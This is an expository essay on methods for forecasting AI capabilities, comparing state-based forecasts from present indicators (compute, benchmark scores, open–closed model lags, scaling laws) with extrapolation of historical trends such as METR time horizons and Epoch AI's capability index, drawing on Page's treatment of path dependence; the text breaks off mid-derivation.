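# Forecasting AI from present indicators or from its history

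## What it means for the future to depend on the present or on the past

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and under what laws. Some forecasters start from measurements of the present, such as test scores, computing power, money committed and laws in force. Others look at how those measurements have changed and project the rate of change forward. Still others hold that the order of past events has made some futures more likely than others, regardless of today's measurements. The disagreement is older than AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from probability theory, economics and political science.

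Suppose two AI developers' best systems both score 100 today on the same capability index. A year ago, one developer's best system scored 80 and the other's scored 95. Should we forecast different scores for them next year?

The simplest forecast is a no-change forecast, which predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, so both developers stay at 100. Hardly anyone believes this for AI, but it is a good baseline because a method that can't beat it is of little use. A trend forecast estimates a rate from past observations and extends it, which gives 120 for the fast developer and 105 for the slow one. A state-based forecast starts from present facts (the score, computing power, staff, money and law) and applies a rule for how such facts lead to later outcomes. If the two developers match on all of those facts, they get the same forecast, regardless of how they reached 100 points.

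### The Markov property

Underneath the state-based answer lies an assumption that mathematicians call the Markov property. A process has it when the present state carries everything that the past could tell you about what comes next. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

P(next | present, past) = P(next | present)

In snakes and ladders, the future depends only on the present. Your chances on the next roll depend on the square you occupy, whether you climbed or slid there. If you deal cards from a single deck and record only the latest card, that record isn't enough to work out the odds for the next one, because they also depend on the cards dealt earlier.

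A Markov score can still rise by, say, ten points a year on average, plus or minus some luck. This average change per period is called the drift. Once you know where both developers stand now, the Markov property rules out expecting a different drift for one of them because it had a fast year.

### Page's distinctions

"History matters" can mean several things, and the political scientist Scott Page complained in *Path Dependence* (2006) that the term "path dependence" no longer distinguished between them. He sorted processes by how much of their past you must know to give the right odds for the next outcome.

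In a state-dependent process, every possible history falls into one of a finite number of states, and the outcome depends only on the current state. Page's example is a central bank that sets its interest rate by a fixed rule from current inflation. Under this rule, two countries with the same inflation today have the same rate, even if their past decades were very different. State dependence is the Markov property with a finite number of states.

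Page calls his next category "phat-dependent" ("phat" is an anagram of "path"). These processes depend on which events happened but not on their order. In full path dependence, the order matters too. He illustrates the difference with jurors who announce their views one after another. A juror who only counts how many earlier jurors said "guilty" is phat-dependent, while one who also gives weight to who spoke first is path-dependent.

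Page calls a process outcome-dependent if the past affects what happens in a given period, and equilibrium-dependent if the past affects the long-run distribution of outcomes. American westward expansion is his example of a process that is outcome-dependent but not equilibrium-dependent, assuming the expansion was coming anyway. Which regions filled up in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, but people would eventually have gone from Ohio to California even without the gold strike. Similarly, which AI company leads in a given year could depend heavily on past luck, while the date by which somebody builds a given capability hardly depends on it. Showing that history matters for which company leads therefore doesn't show that it matters for when the capability arrives.

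If a process has finitely many states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from any state to any other, then it has a single long-run distribution that doesn't depend on its early history. Page calls this the Ergodic Theorem and thinks that historians neglect it. Anyone who says that the past determines the distant future has to say which condition fails. That isn't hard to do for AI, but it has to be done case by case. For example, nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the process can't return to a state in which they were private.

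### A Pólya urn, draw by draw

The Pólya urn is the standard toy model of a self-reinforcing process. It starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. Each maroon draw makes the next maroon draw more likely, but Page says the urn is not an example of path dependence, and four draws are enough to show why.

Suppose that the draws give three maroons and one brown. The table follows two orders in which that can happen.

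| Draw | Brown comes last: chance of this draw | Urn afterwards | Brown comes first: chance of this draw | Urn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | maroon, 1/2 | 2 maroon, 1 brown | brown, 1/2 | 1 maroon, 2 brown |
| 2 | maroon, 2/3 | 3 maroon, 1 brown | maroon, 1/3 | 2 maroon, 2 brown |
| 3 | maroon, 3/4 | 4 maroon, 1 brown | maroon, 2/4 | 3 maroon, 2 brown |
| 4 | brown, 1/5 | 4 maroon, 2 brown | maroon, 3/5 | 4 maroon, 2 brown |

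Both routes end with the same six balls, so the chance that the fifth draw is maroon is 4/6 either way. The routes are also equally likely, because the four chances in either column multiply to 6/120, or 1 in 20. Once we know the totals, knowing the order therefore doesn't help us predict later draws.

The totals matter a great deal, though. If the first four draws had all been brown, only one of the six balls in the urn would have been maroon, and the chance of drawing maroon on the fifth would have been 1/6. Over many draws the share of maroon balls settles, but it can settle at any level, such as 80% in one run and 37% in another. The urn is therefore equilibrium-dependent and phat-dependent, but not path-dependent, because the order of the draws doesn't matter.

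Small changes to the rule give quite different behaviour. If you add a ball of the opposite colour each time, an opening maroon draw cuts the chance of another from 1/2 to 1/3. Every draw still affects the next one, but the shares always drift back towards half and half. Page also describes an urn in which the same draws give very different forecasts depending on their order. It starts from the same two balls, but the number of balls added doubles with each draw, from one to two to four to eight. In the same two sequences as before, if brown comes last, the urn holds 8 maroon and 9 brown balls, and the chance of maroon on the fifth draw is 47%. If brown comes first, it holds 15 maroon and 2 brown, and the chance is 88%.

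David's *Path Dependence* (2005) agrees with Page on the arithmetic but uses the term more broadly. It describes random path-dependent processes as "non-ergodic", which roughly means that their past never stops affecting them, and it counts the Pólya urn among them. Page's narrower usage is more helpful for forecasting AI because it distinguishes processes in which the totals of past events matter from those in which their order matters. In that usage, path dependence means that the order of past events changes what is likely next even when the present state is the same.

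The narrow definition also leads to a test. Jackson and Kollman's *A Formulation of Path Dependence with an Empirical Example* works out what Page's definition implies for ordinary statistical models of a series over time. Many such models have an autoregressive parameter, the fraction of last period's value that carries over into this one. If it is 0.5, a sudden jump of 8 points shrinks to 1 after three periods. If it is 1, the jump never shrinks. The paper finds that path dependence in the common models requires this parameter to vary over time and reach 1 at some point. It has to vary because, if every shock carried over in full forever, the shocks would add up to the same total in any order. A single short series of AI scores won't easily show that such a demanding condition holds.

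### What counts as the state

The urns are a slightly artificial example. Anyone allowed to look inside one, including the doubling urn, could count the balls and give the correct odds without knowing any past draws, so the history was useful only as a substitute for looking.

*What Is a Macrostate?* gives a simpler example from physics, a particle moving at constant velocity. If you record only its position, the process isn't Markov, because you need the last two positions to work out the next. If you also record its velocity, the present record is enough. The particle moves the same way in either case. *Unified trajectory criterion for quantum and classical non-Markovianity* (2025) makes the general point that the Markov property belongs to the description of a process and is not intrinsic to the process itself.

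The same treatment works for the two developers. Write x for the score and v for the change over the past year. The trend forecast is that next year's score will be x + v and that v will stay the same. Applying this rule takes two years of scores, or only today's values if we describe each developer by the pair (x, v). The fast developer is at (100, +20) and the slow one is at (100, +5), so they are in different states even though their scores are equal. A state-based forecaster who includes "current rate of progress" among the present facts will therefore give the same forecasts as the trend forecaster, 120 and 105. Some of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether to count the rate of progress as a fact about the present or about the past.

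Formally, any process that depends on its past can be rewritten as one that depends only on its present state, if the state includes enough of the past. *Quantum stochastic processes and quantum non-Markovian phenomena* (2020) shows this with coin flips whose next result depends on the last two. Treating each pair of flips as one state turns the process into a four-state Markov chain. Page points out that if the state may be the entire history, every process is state-dependent and the term no longer excludes anything, so he requires the set of states to be finite and fixed in advance.

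Forecasters have a more practical reason to limit how much history they include in a state. If they sort a score into ten bands, a single year has ten possible states, but a three-year history has a thousand. No developer has ever occupied most of those, so there is no data for estimating the odds of what comes next. A rate of change is attractive because it summarizes a lot of history in one extra number. But the pair (x, v) doesn't record whether a developer's safety team was in place before or after its product took off, and someone who thinks this order matters will want it in the state or will say that the state is incomplete.

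How much of the past belongs in the state also depends on how far ahead you are looking. *Memory Effects in Quantum Processes* (2019) notes that position alone is enough for a cloud of particles on timescales long enough for them to "forget" their initial velocity. If a developer's fast year was mostly luck that fades within months, v helps with next quarter's forecast but is nearly useless for one ten years out. If the fast pace persists, v matters more the further you look, so the 15-point gap between the two forecasts for next year grows to 75 points after five years. The trend forecaster assumes that the pace will persist, and relabelling the rate as a present fact doesn't make that assumption any safer.

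### History as data and history as cause

Suppose scores follow the simplest growing process, in which each year adds a constant drift plus some noise. If you know the drift, past scores add nothing to a forecast made from today's score. If you don't, you can only estimate it from the record. So a forecaster can have good reason to study history even when the process is fully Markov, meaning that the past affects the future only through the present. The order of the yearly changes doesn't matter for this estimate, because the average yearly change over a decade is the last score minus the first, divided by ten.

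If history is a cause, past events changed the process that produces future events. A different past would then change the future itself, not just our estimate of it.

It is hard to tell by watching whether past events change the odds of future ones or only provide evidence about them. Suppose we replace the Pólya urn with a bent coin, maroon on one side and brown on the other, whose bias is unknown, with every possible value equally likely beforehand. After three maroons and one brown, Laplace's rule of succession gives the correct probability of maroon on the next toss as (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 4/6. This is the same as the urn's probability, and the two agree for every sequence of every length. Yet each draw from the urn changes the odds of the next, while the coin's bias stays fixed and the tosses only give the observer information about it. Telling them apart would require intervening. Adding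 a maroon draw to the urn's history by hand, with its extra ball, makes later maroons more likely, but placing the coin maroon side up has no effect on later tosses.

The fast developer may simply have better researchers, in which case last year's 20 points revealed a strength it already had. Or the fast year may have *made* it faster, for example because its new models now write much of the code for the next ones. Both explanations support a forecast above 105, so the forecast alone gives no reason to choose between them. But they imply different results if somebody intervened, for instance by giving the slow developer the same coding tools or holding the fast one back for a year, so the distinction matters more to a regulator than to someone placing a bet.

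Labour economists have argued over this problem for decades. The economist James Heckman, in a paper whose first draft circulated in 1977, looked at why people who have been through some event are likelier to go through it again. Experience may change them. Or they may differ in lasting ways that nobody measured, so that past experience is only a proxy for those differences; Heckman called that case "spurious state dependence". *Teenage Participation in Economic Activities* states the genuine case as a comparison: a youth who has had the experience later behaves differently from an otherwise identical youth who has not. (The vocabulary is a trap. Heckman's "state dependence" means that past experience has a real effect, while Page's means that nothing beyond the present state counts.)

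This comparison is hard to make because it requires identical subjects, and identical AI developers are even harder to find than identical youths. *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (2014), a history of the idea, concludes that one cannot separate the effects of past experience from other unobserved differences between people. That may be too pessimistic for labour surveys, where researchers follow thousands of people and sometimes find a natural experiment, but it seems about right for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers and one history to study. This problem doesn't undermine trend forecasts, which need history only as data. Claims that the order of events affects the outcome need different evidence, usually a detailed account of the mechanism.

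### The measures

A score is usually derived from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions with a rule for marking them. Any one benchmark distinguishes between models only within a narrow range of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Recent models, meanwhile, would all get close to full marks on WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles.

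Their remedy is to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, with the expected score given by

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores about 73%, and one half a unit below scores about 27%. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same approach, rescaled and with continuously updated data, in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. No dates enter the calculation, so when the numbers climb steadily over time, the method hasn't built that in.

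The evaluation organisation METR uses a more tangible unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and that each additional 0.19 points on their scale corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and how well either measure reflects ability outside the test is a separate question.

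Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so a developer that also doubles its physical computing over that year has about twelve times as much effective compute. The sixfold figure is uncertain, because their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on which family of models they used for calibration.

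With these measures, we can ask the opening question about real models. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 (in its high-effort setting) and xAI's Grok 4 tie at 2.51. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after Grok 4, performed at a similar level with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Someone who knows only the scores would treat GPT-5 and Grok 4 as near neighbours, while someone who also tracks computation would say that their makers are in rather different positions. Trend forecasters should not assume that such a saving will recur every month. A fivefold saving each month would compound to 5 to the twelfth power in a year, or about 244 million times, an absurd extrapolation that Ho and colleagues flag as a mistake to avoid. A rate belongs in the state only if it is measured over a long enough period to be meaningful.

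Comparing methods fairly requires a backtest, which fits a method to data up to some past date and checks its predictions against what followed. Ho and colleagues ran one from the start of September 2024, extending the straight line that frontier scores had followed until then. The forecast was slightly too low over the next year, probably because developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such a lasting change in the rate or rule of a series is called a structural break. They deliberately chose about the worst date available for their method, so the small miss is mildly encouraging for trend forecasts but is little evidence of how well the method would do from a typical starting date.

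Forecasters usually summarize the misses with root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. Squaring gives large misses more weight, which can change which method scores better. Suppose that next year the fast developer reaches 108 and the slow one 106. The no-change forecast misses by 8 and 6, an average of 7, while the trend forecast misses by 12 and 1, an average of 6.5. The trend forecast has the smaller average miss but the larger RMSE, 8.5 compared with 7.1, because of its large miss on the fast developer.

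## The case for forecasting from present indicators

Developers make AI systems out of computation, data, algorithms and the work of their staff. A chip performs the same multiplications whether it was bought in a hurry or ordered years ahead, and an algorithm works equally well for the team that discovered it and a team that read about it. If two developers have the same chips, data, methods, people and money today, those resources already include whatever each developer gained from its past. This is the Markov property again, applied to a list of resources instead of a single score.

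Forecasts from present indicators also respond sooner to sudden changes. If a government halved the supply of AI chips tomorrow, a forecast based on the number of chips would change the same day, while a line fitted to three years of model scores would change only after several disappointing models.

But the list can't produce a forecast without a rule for getting from today's facts to later ones. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, compares AI to a pot of water that isn't bubbling yet but has gone from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit and will bubble at 212°. He uses the rise from 70° to show that the water is on its way. A state-based forecaster could instead use the current temperature and the burner's power. Heating a litre of water from 150° to 212° takes about 144 kilojoules, so a one-kilowatt burner does it in about 144 seconds if no heat escapes. This calculation needs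 no earlier temperature, but it does rely on known physics, and AI forecasters have to find a substitute for that.

### The lag between closed and open models

Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Closed models stay on their developers' servers. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the ECI. If that lag holds, the best closed score today is a forecast of the best open-weight score about four months from now.

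For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI measured the lag by taking the best open model released by then and finding the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recomputed the scores. An open model counted as matching the frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is generous, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model's central score must be higher.

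Four real models show how this works.

| Model | Access | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Closed models therefore passed its score on 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out, five months before Kimi K2.6 did. The lag grows each day until a better open model comes out, then drops, so by 28 May it had reached a little over six months. The published lags are averages over this rise and fall, and a particular model's lag could easily differ from them by several weeks.

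GPT-5.5 Pro was released in April 2026. A four-month lag predicts an open model statistically level with it in late August, and a six-month lag predicts one with a higher score in late October. A no-change forecast keeps open models near an ECI score of 151.60. Moonshot announced its next open model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, and Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that it might rival the best American systems. That would be well ahead of both lag-based forecasts, but a launch-day impression is weaker evidence than an ECI score.

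A trend forecast for October gives almost the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and half a year at that pace would take Kimi K2.6 from 151.60 to 158.6. The two methods agree because open models that trail a steadily rising frontier by a fixed lag also rise steadily. The forecasts diverge when the frontier changes pace. If closed developers stopped improving their models, open scores would level off within months under the lag rule, while the trend forecast would keep rising.

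The lag rule also works only over short horizons. To forecast the open models of 2028, you need to know how capable the best closed models will be in 2027 or 2028, which the rule can't predict. The lag varies too. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. When Epoch AI compared countries instead, Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, but the gap had ranged from four to 14 months.

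The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, compared with private ones whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the public tests.

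Open models may catch up in practical usefulness on yet another schedule. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay closed developers for. I would not use a lag measured on exam-style questions to predict when companies will switch to open models.

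### The pipeline

Part of next year's AI will come from data centres now under construction, hardware on order and unreleased models. To make a pipeline forecast, forecasters count these and work out when each will be ready.

The shortest stage of the pipeline is between training a model and releasing it. According to Epoch AI's model table, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Its ECI is 147.27, compared with 142.83 for its predecessor, o1. Someone who counted announced models as well as released ones had almost four months' notice that a better OpenAI model was coming, without extending any trend. However, o3's ECI only became available after the announcement.

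Other models never get a release date. The same table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which the company described in May 2026, as unreleased. Epoch AI adds that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. When they do, the best existing models are more capable than the public ones, and only insiders know enough about them to make the better forecast.

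Spending on data centres comes before the models that are trained in them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, had quadrupled since GPT-4's release and was on track with Epoch's previous projection. It also reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. This makes it harder to predict better models from new data centres, because developers can use the capacity to train the next model or to serve customers of the current one, and a shortage pushes them towards serving customers.

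Companies also delay and cancel plans, so a forecaster shouldn't just add up the announcements. Suppose a company plans to open three one-gigawatt data centres by the end of next year. One is nearly finished and has a 90% chance of opening on time, one is half built and has a 60% chance, and one has only a permit and a 30% chance. The expected capacity by the deadline is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3, or 1.8 gigawatts instead of three. If the delays are independent, the chance that none opens on time is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 3%. But a funding squeeze could stop all three at once, so the chance that none opens on time is probably higher.

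### From inputs to capability

A gigawatt isn't a capability, so the pipeline forecaster needs another rule that turns inputs into performance. Scaling laws are the usual choice. In the simplest version, a developer trains several models to the same recipe at increasing sizes and fits a straight line to the logarithms of error and computation:

log(error) = α + β log(C)

Here C is the training computation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and β is negative. If β is −0.1, using ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10 to the power −0.1, or about 0.79. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by the same 21%.

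But α and β depend on the training recipe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that nearly three years later Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter as much. A forecaster who knew only these amounts would have ranked GPT-4 higher, but Kimi K2.5 scores 148.22 on the ECI and the original GPT-4 scores 125.96.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way round this. Instead of training new models, they used existing public ones from many families, a family being a set of models that share a recipe but differ in size. They assumed that a short list of capability numbers, S, stands between computation and performance:

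S ≈ θ_f log(C) + ν_f

standard benchmark results ≈ γ · S

performance on a complex task ≈ σ(β · S + α)

The subscript f, which marks what differs between model families, appears only in the first line. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into capability, but two models with the same S get the same prediction on the complex task, regardless of who trained them or how. This is the closest the scaling literature comes to claiming that the present state is enough for a forecast, and it has the advantage of being testable.

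Ruan and colleagues collected 77 models from 21 families. Three capability numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' benchmark results, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. They then fitted the last equation to weaker models and used it to predict the performance of stronger ones. In the standard split, they fitted it to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the performance of the other 30.

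Earlier researchers had called some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, emergent because models seemed to jump from guessing to competence without warning. Capability numbers predicted these jumps much better than computation did. In a separate test on agent benchmarks, where a model must act over many steps, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance accurately from weaker models. They also published their fitted equations in May 2024, before 20 more models came out, and the predictions for those models held up well.

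These results are impressive, but most are forecasts only in a limited sense. You need a model's benchmark results to work out its S, so the model must already exist. For a future model you need the first equation, and θ and ν are unknown for a family that nobody has trained. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem with a statistical model that includes the differences between families and aims to generalise beyond the observed models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that observational scaling laws predict better than laws based on computation or parameter count. This supports including measured capability in the state, but is less helpful to a forecaster who has only the inputs.

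*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a model can score with a given amount of training computation. Using data from thousands of open-weight models, it fits a curve for each of six benchmarks to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of computation. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

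They then fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. If the same amount of computation still gives the same performance, about 2% of the new models should beat the old curve. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of that target, which means anywhere from 0% to 4%. Across all six, the curve missed the target by 2.2 points on average, while a flat line that ignored computation missed it by 3.6. So knowing the computation helped, though less than I would have expected.

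The mathematics curve kept moving up. In a related fit based on model size, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Their period-by-period tests also covered only levels of computation that appeared in both periods. They show whether the same amount of computation yields the same score as before, but someone forecasting the frontier needs to know what score a model will reach with more computation than anyone has yet used.

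### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

If every model scores zero on a task, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate and little data to fit a scaling law to. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at a minimal level. For tasks that AI cannot do at all or does very badly, he recommends reasoning from underlying causes, such as the brain's use of resources, the available training data and the cost of telling a model whether it succeeded.

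His historical example is a table of what AI could do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016. It left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were among the most prominent uses of AI by 2025. Extrapolating from the abilities in the table would not have led anyone to predict those uses.

In the essay, Erdil criticizes forecasts from present capability just as strongly. His example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of how much AI would add to economic output over ten years. In the estimate, about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models, and 23% of those are worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Automation saves 30% of the labour cost on those tasks, and labour is half of their total cost, so they become 15% cheaper. This raises productivity on them by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying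 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's published 0.7%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a better version of today's language models, but he objects that in ten years AI will do many tasks outside the 20%.

So the essay supports forecasting from the present only if the present state includes causes as well as visible abilities. Karnofsky's analogy of a pot illustrates this, since bubbles are a poor guide to when water will boil. Erdil takes his causes from the human brain, which shows that about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10²⁴ operations of training and a lifetime's data are enough for any task people can do. (Bio Anchors, the forecast Karnofsky finds most informative, also starts from the brain.) Developers already have that much computation, and for most tasks they have the data. They lack an algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations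 of search.

Erdil then assumes that the search is equally likely to succeed at any power of ten between the computation the field has used so far and 10⁴⁵. If the total so far is 10³⁰ and grows a thousandfold by 2030, the field will cover three of the remaining 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

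The starting point matters little. Taking 10²⁶, the low end of his range, gives three powers out of 19, or 16% before halving. The result depends mostly on spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten, which is a guess. This is still better than extrapolating from a record of zeros, but the 10% is not a measurement. The thousandfold growth in computation is also a projection, so this argument from causes depends on a forecast of its main input.

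### Rules estimated from the past

One objection is that these rules all came from history. Epoch estimated the four-month lag from five months of releases. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to old models, and any estimate of the chance that a half-built data centre opens on time depends on how often similar ones did.

Defenders can reply that someone also had to measure how much heat it takes to warm a litre of water, but we can predict how a pot will warm without knowing its history. Their rules likewise use history only as data. I think this reply succeeds, but it means that they still need the historical record. Both camps estimate something from the past and assume that it will stay fixed. Trend forecasters do this with the rate of progress, and state-based forecasters do it with the lag, the completion rate or the efficiency of a training recipe. The useful question is which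 of these quantities is the most stable.

Forecasts of AI capability from inputs have a mixed record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing attempts to predict task performance at large scale from pretraining loss at small scale, where pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text during its main phase of training. Only 39% of cases closely fitted a linear scaling law, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Training methods can also change the trend for the whole frontier. Epoch AI reports progress of 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models.

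Defenders answer that when a relation shifts, the state was missing a variable. Some evidence supports this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size, architecture and even the way a model splits up text, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Adding the data to the state removes much of the apparent disorder. Similarly, the mathematics curve of Zhang and colleagues may have moved because their state includes pretraining compute but not the methods that developers apply afterwards.

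This answer is often right, but anyone can defend a failed rule by naming a missing variable afterwards, which is why Page wanted the set of states fixed in advance. A forecaster in early 2024 might have listed computation, data, algorithms and staff but left out training models to reason at length, and so had no estimate of its effect. Even computation is hard to estimate when developers don't publish how much they use.

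A state-based forecaster could have reacted sooner. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and from that day anyone could add the new method to their list of indicators. A trend forecaster who looked only at scores needed several more releases to tell whether the slope had changed or one model had happened to score well. The state-based forecaster would have known that something had changed, but would still have had to guess by how much.

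## The case for extrapolating the historical rate

The historical rate of AI progress is the net effect of everything that raised capabilities, including causes nobody had noticed, and everything that held them back. A forecaster who extrapolates that rate therefore doesn't need to list the causes, and any such list would leave some out. A list from early 2024, for example, might have omitted training models to reason at length. If next year's mix of causes is about as productive as last year's, the rate will be about the same, even if the causes are new.

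A total also tends to vary less, relative to its size, than the parts that make it up. Suppose that 25 unrelated sources of improvement each add one point a year to a score on average, with a standard deviation of one point, so any one of them could easily add nothing. Together they add an average of 25 points a year with a standard deviation of five, which is 20% of the average, compared with 100% for a single source. Real sources of AI progress are related, because most of them depend on funding and would slow together if it were cut, so the true total is less steady than this.

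In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) looked at dozens of technologies. They concluded that the reasons costs moved in a given year differ for each technology, but that the long-term trends are consistent enough to forecast without knowing those reasons.

### METR's line and Epoch AI's line

METR's forecast has two stages. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first estimated a time horizon for each model. They assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran each model about eight times per task. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%.

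The second stage is an ordinary straight-line fit to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025:

log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by a constant percentage, and the doubling time is log(2)/β, where β is the line's slope. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The endpoints give a similar figure. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or one about every 190 days. The fitted doubling time is longer because o3 lies above the line.

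METR uses the models' release dates only in the second stage of its analysis, after it has estimated their time horizons. The exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding, as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They criticize how METR estimates the horizons but don't challenge this finding. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

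Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so choosing tasks that are easy for AI would lengthen every model's horizon. If all the horizons were ten times too long, their logarithms would all be too high by the same amount and the slope wouldn't change. Correcting the mistake would delay each forecast by the time a tenfold rise takes, which is 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years at 207 days per doubling.

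Extending the line to a horizon of one working month, counted as 167 hours, gives a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Starting instead from o3's 110 minutes, with the same doubling time, gives December 2028. The second date is earlier because it relies on o3's lead over the line being permanent, whereas the first relies on later models falling back towards the line. Farmer and Lafond compared the two approaches on technology costs and found that starting from the latest value was more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts.

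Epoch AI fits a similar trend to a different measure. Ho and colleagues found that the capability scores of models that set a new record at release rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 at high effort (2.65). Three more years at that pace would bring the frontier to about 4.4 in October 2028. On the rescaled ECI, the corresponding rate is 14 points a year since September 2024, the rate used in the trend forecast for open models.

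Since 0.19 units correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 0.55 units a year means a doubling about every four months. METR's long-run rate is one every seven months. The two organisations' rates are much closer if METR uses only models from 2023 onwards, which suggests that a forecast depends heavily on the period the forecaster chooses.

### When past changes improve a forecast

A trend forecaster has to estimate the drift, and a bad estimate can be worse than none. Suppose that a score moves each year by a true drift m plus noise with an average of zero and a variance of s². (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so s is the typical size of a year's departure from the drift.) If the score is y today, then k years from now it will be

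y + mk + the sum of k years' noise

The no-change forecast is simply y, so it misses by mk plus the accumulated noise. If the noise in different years is independent, the variances add up to s²k, and the expected squared error is

no-change forecast: m²k² + s²k

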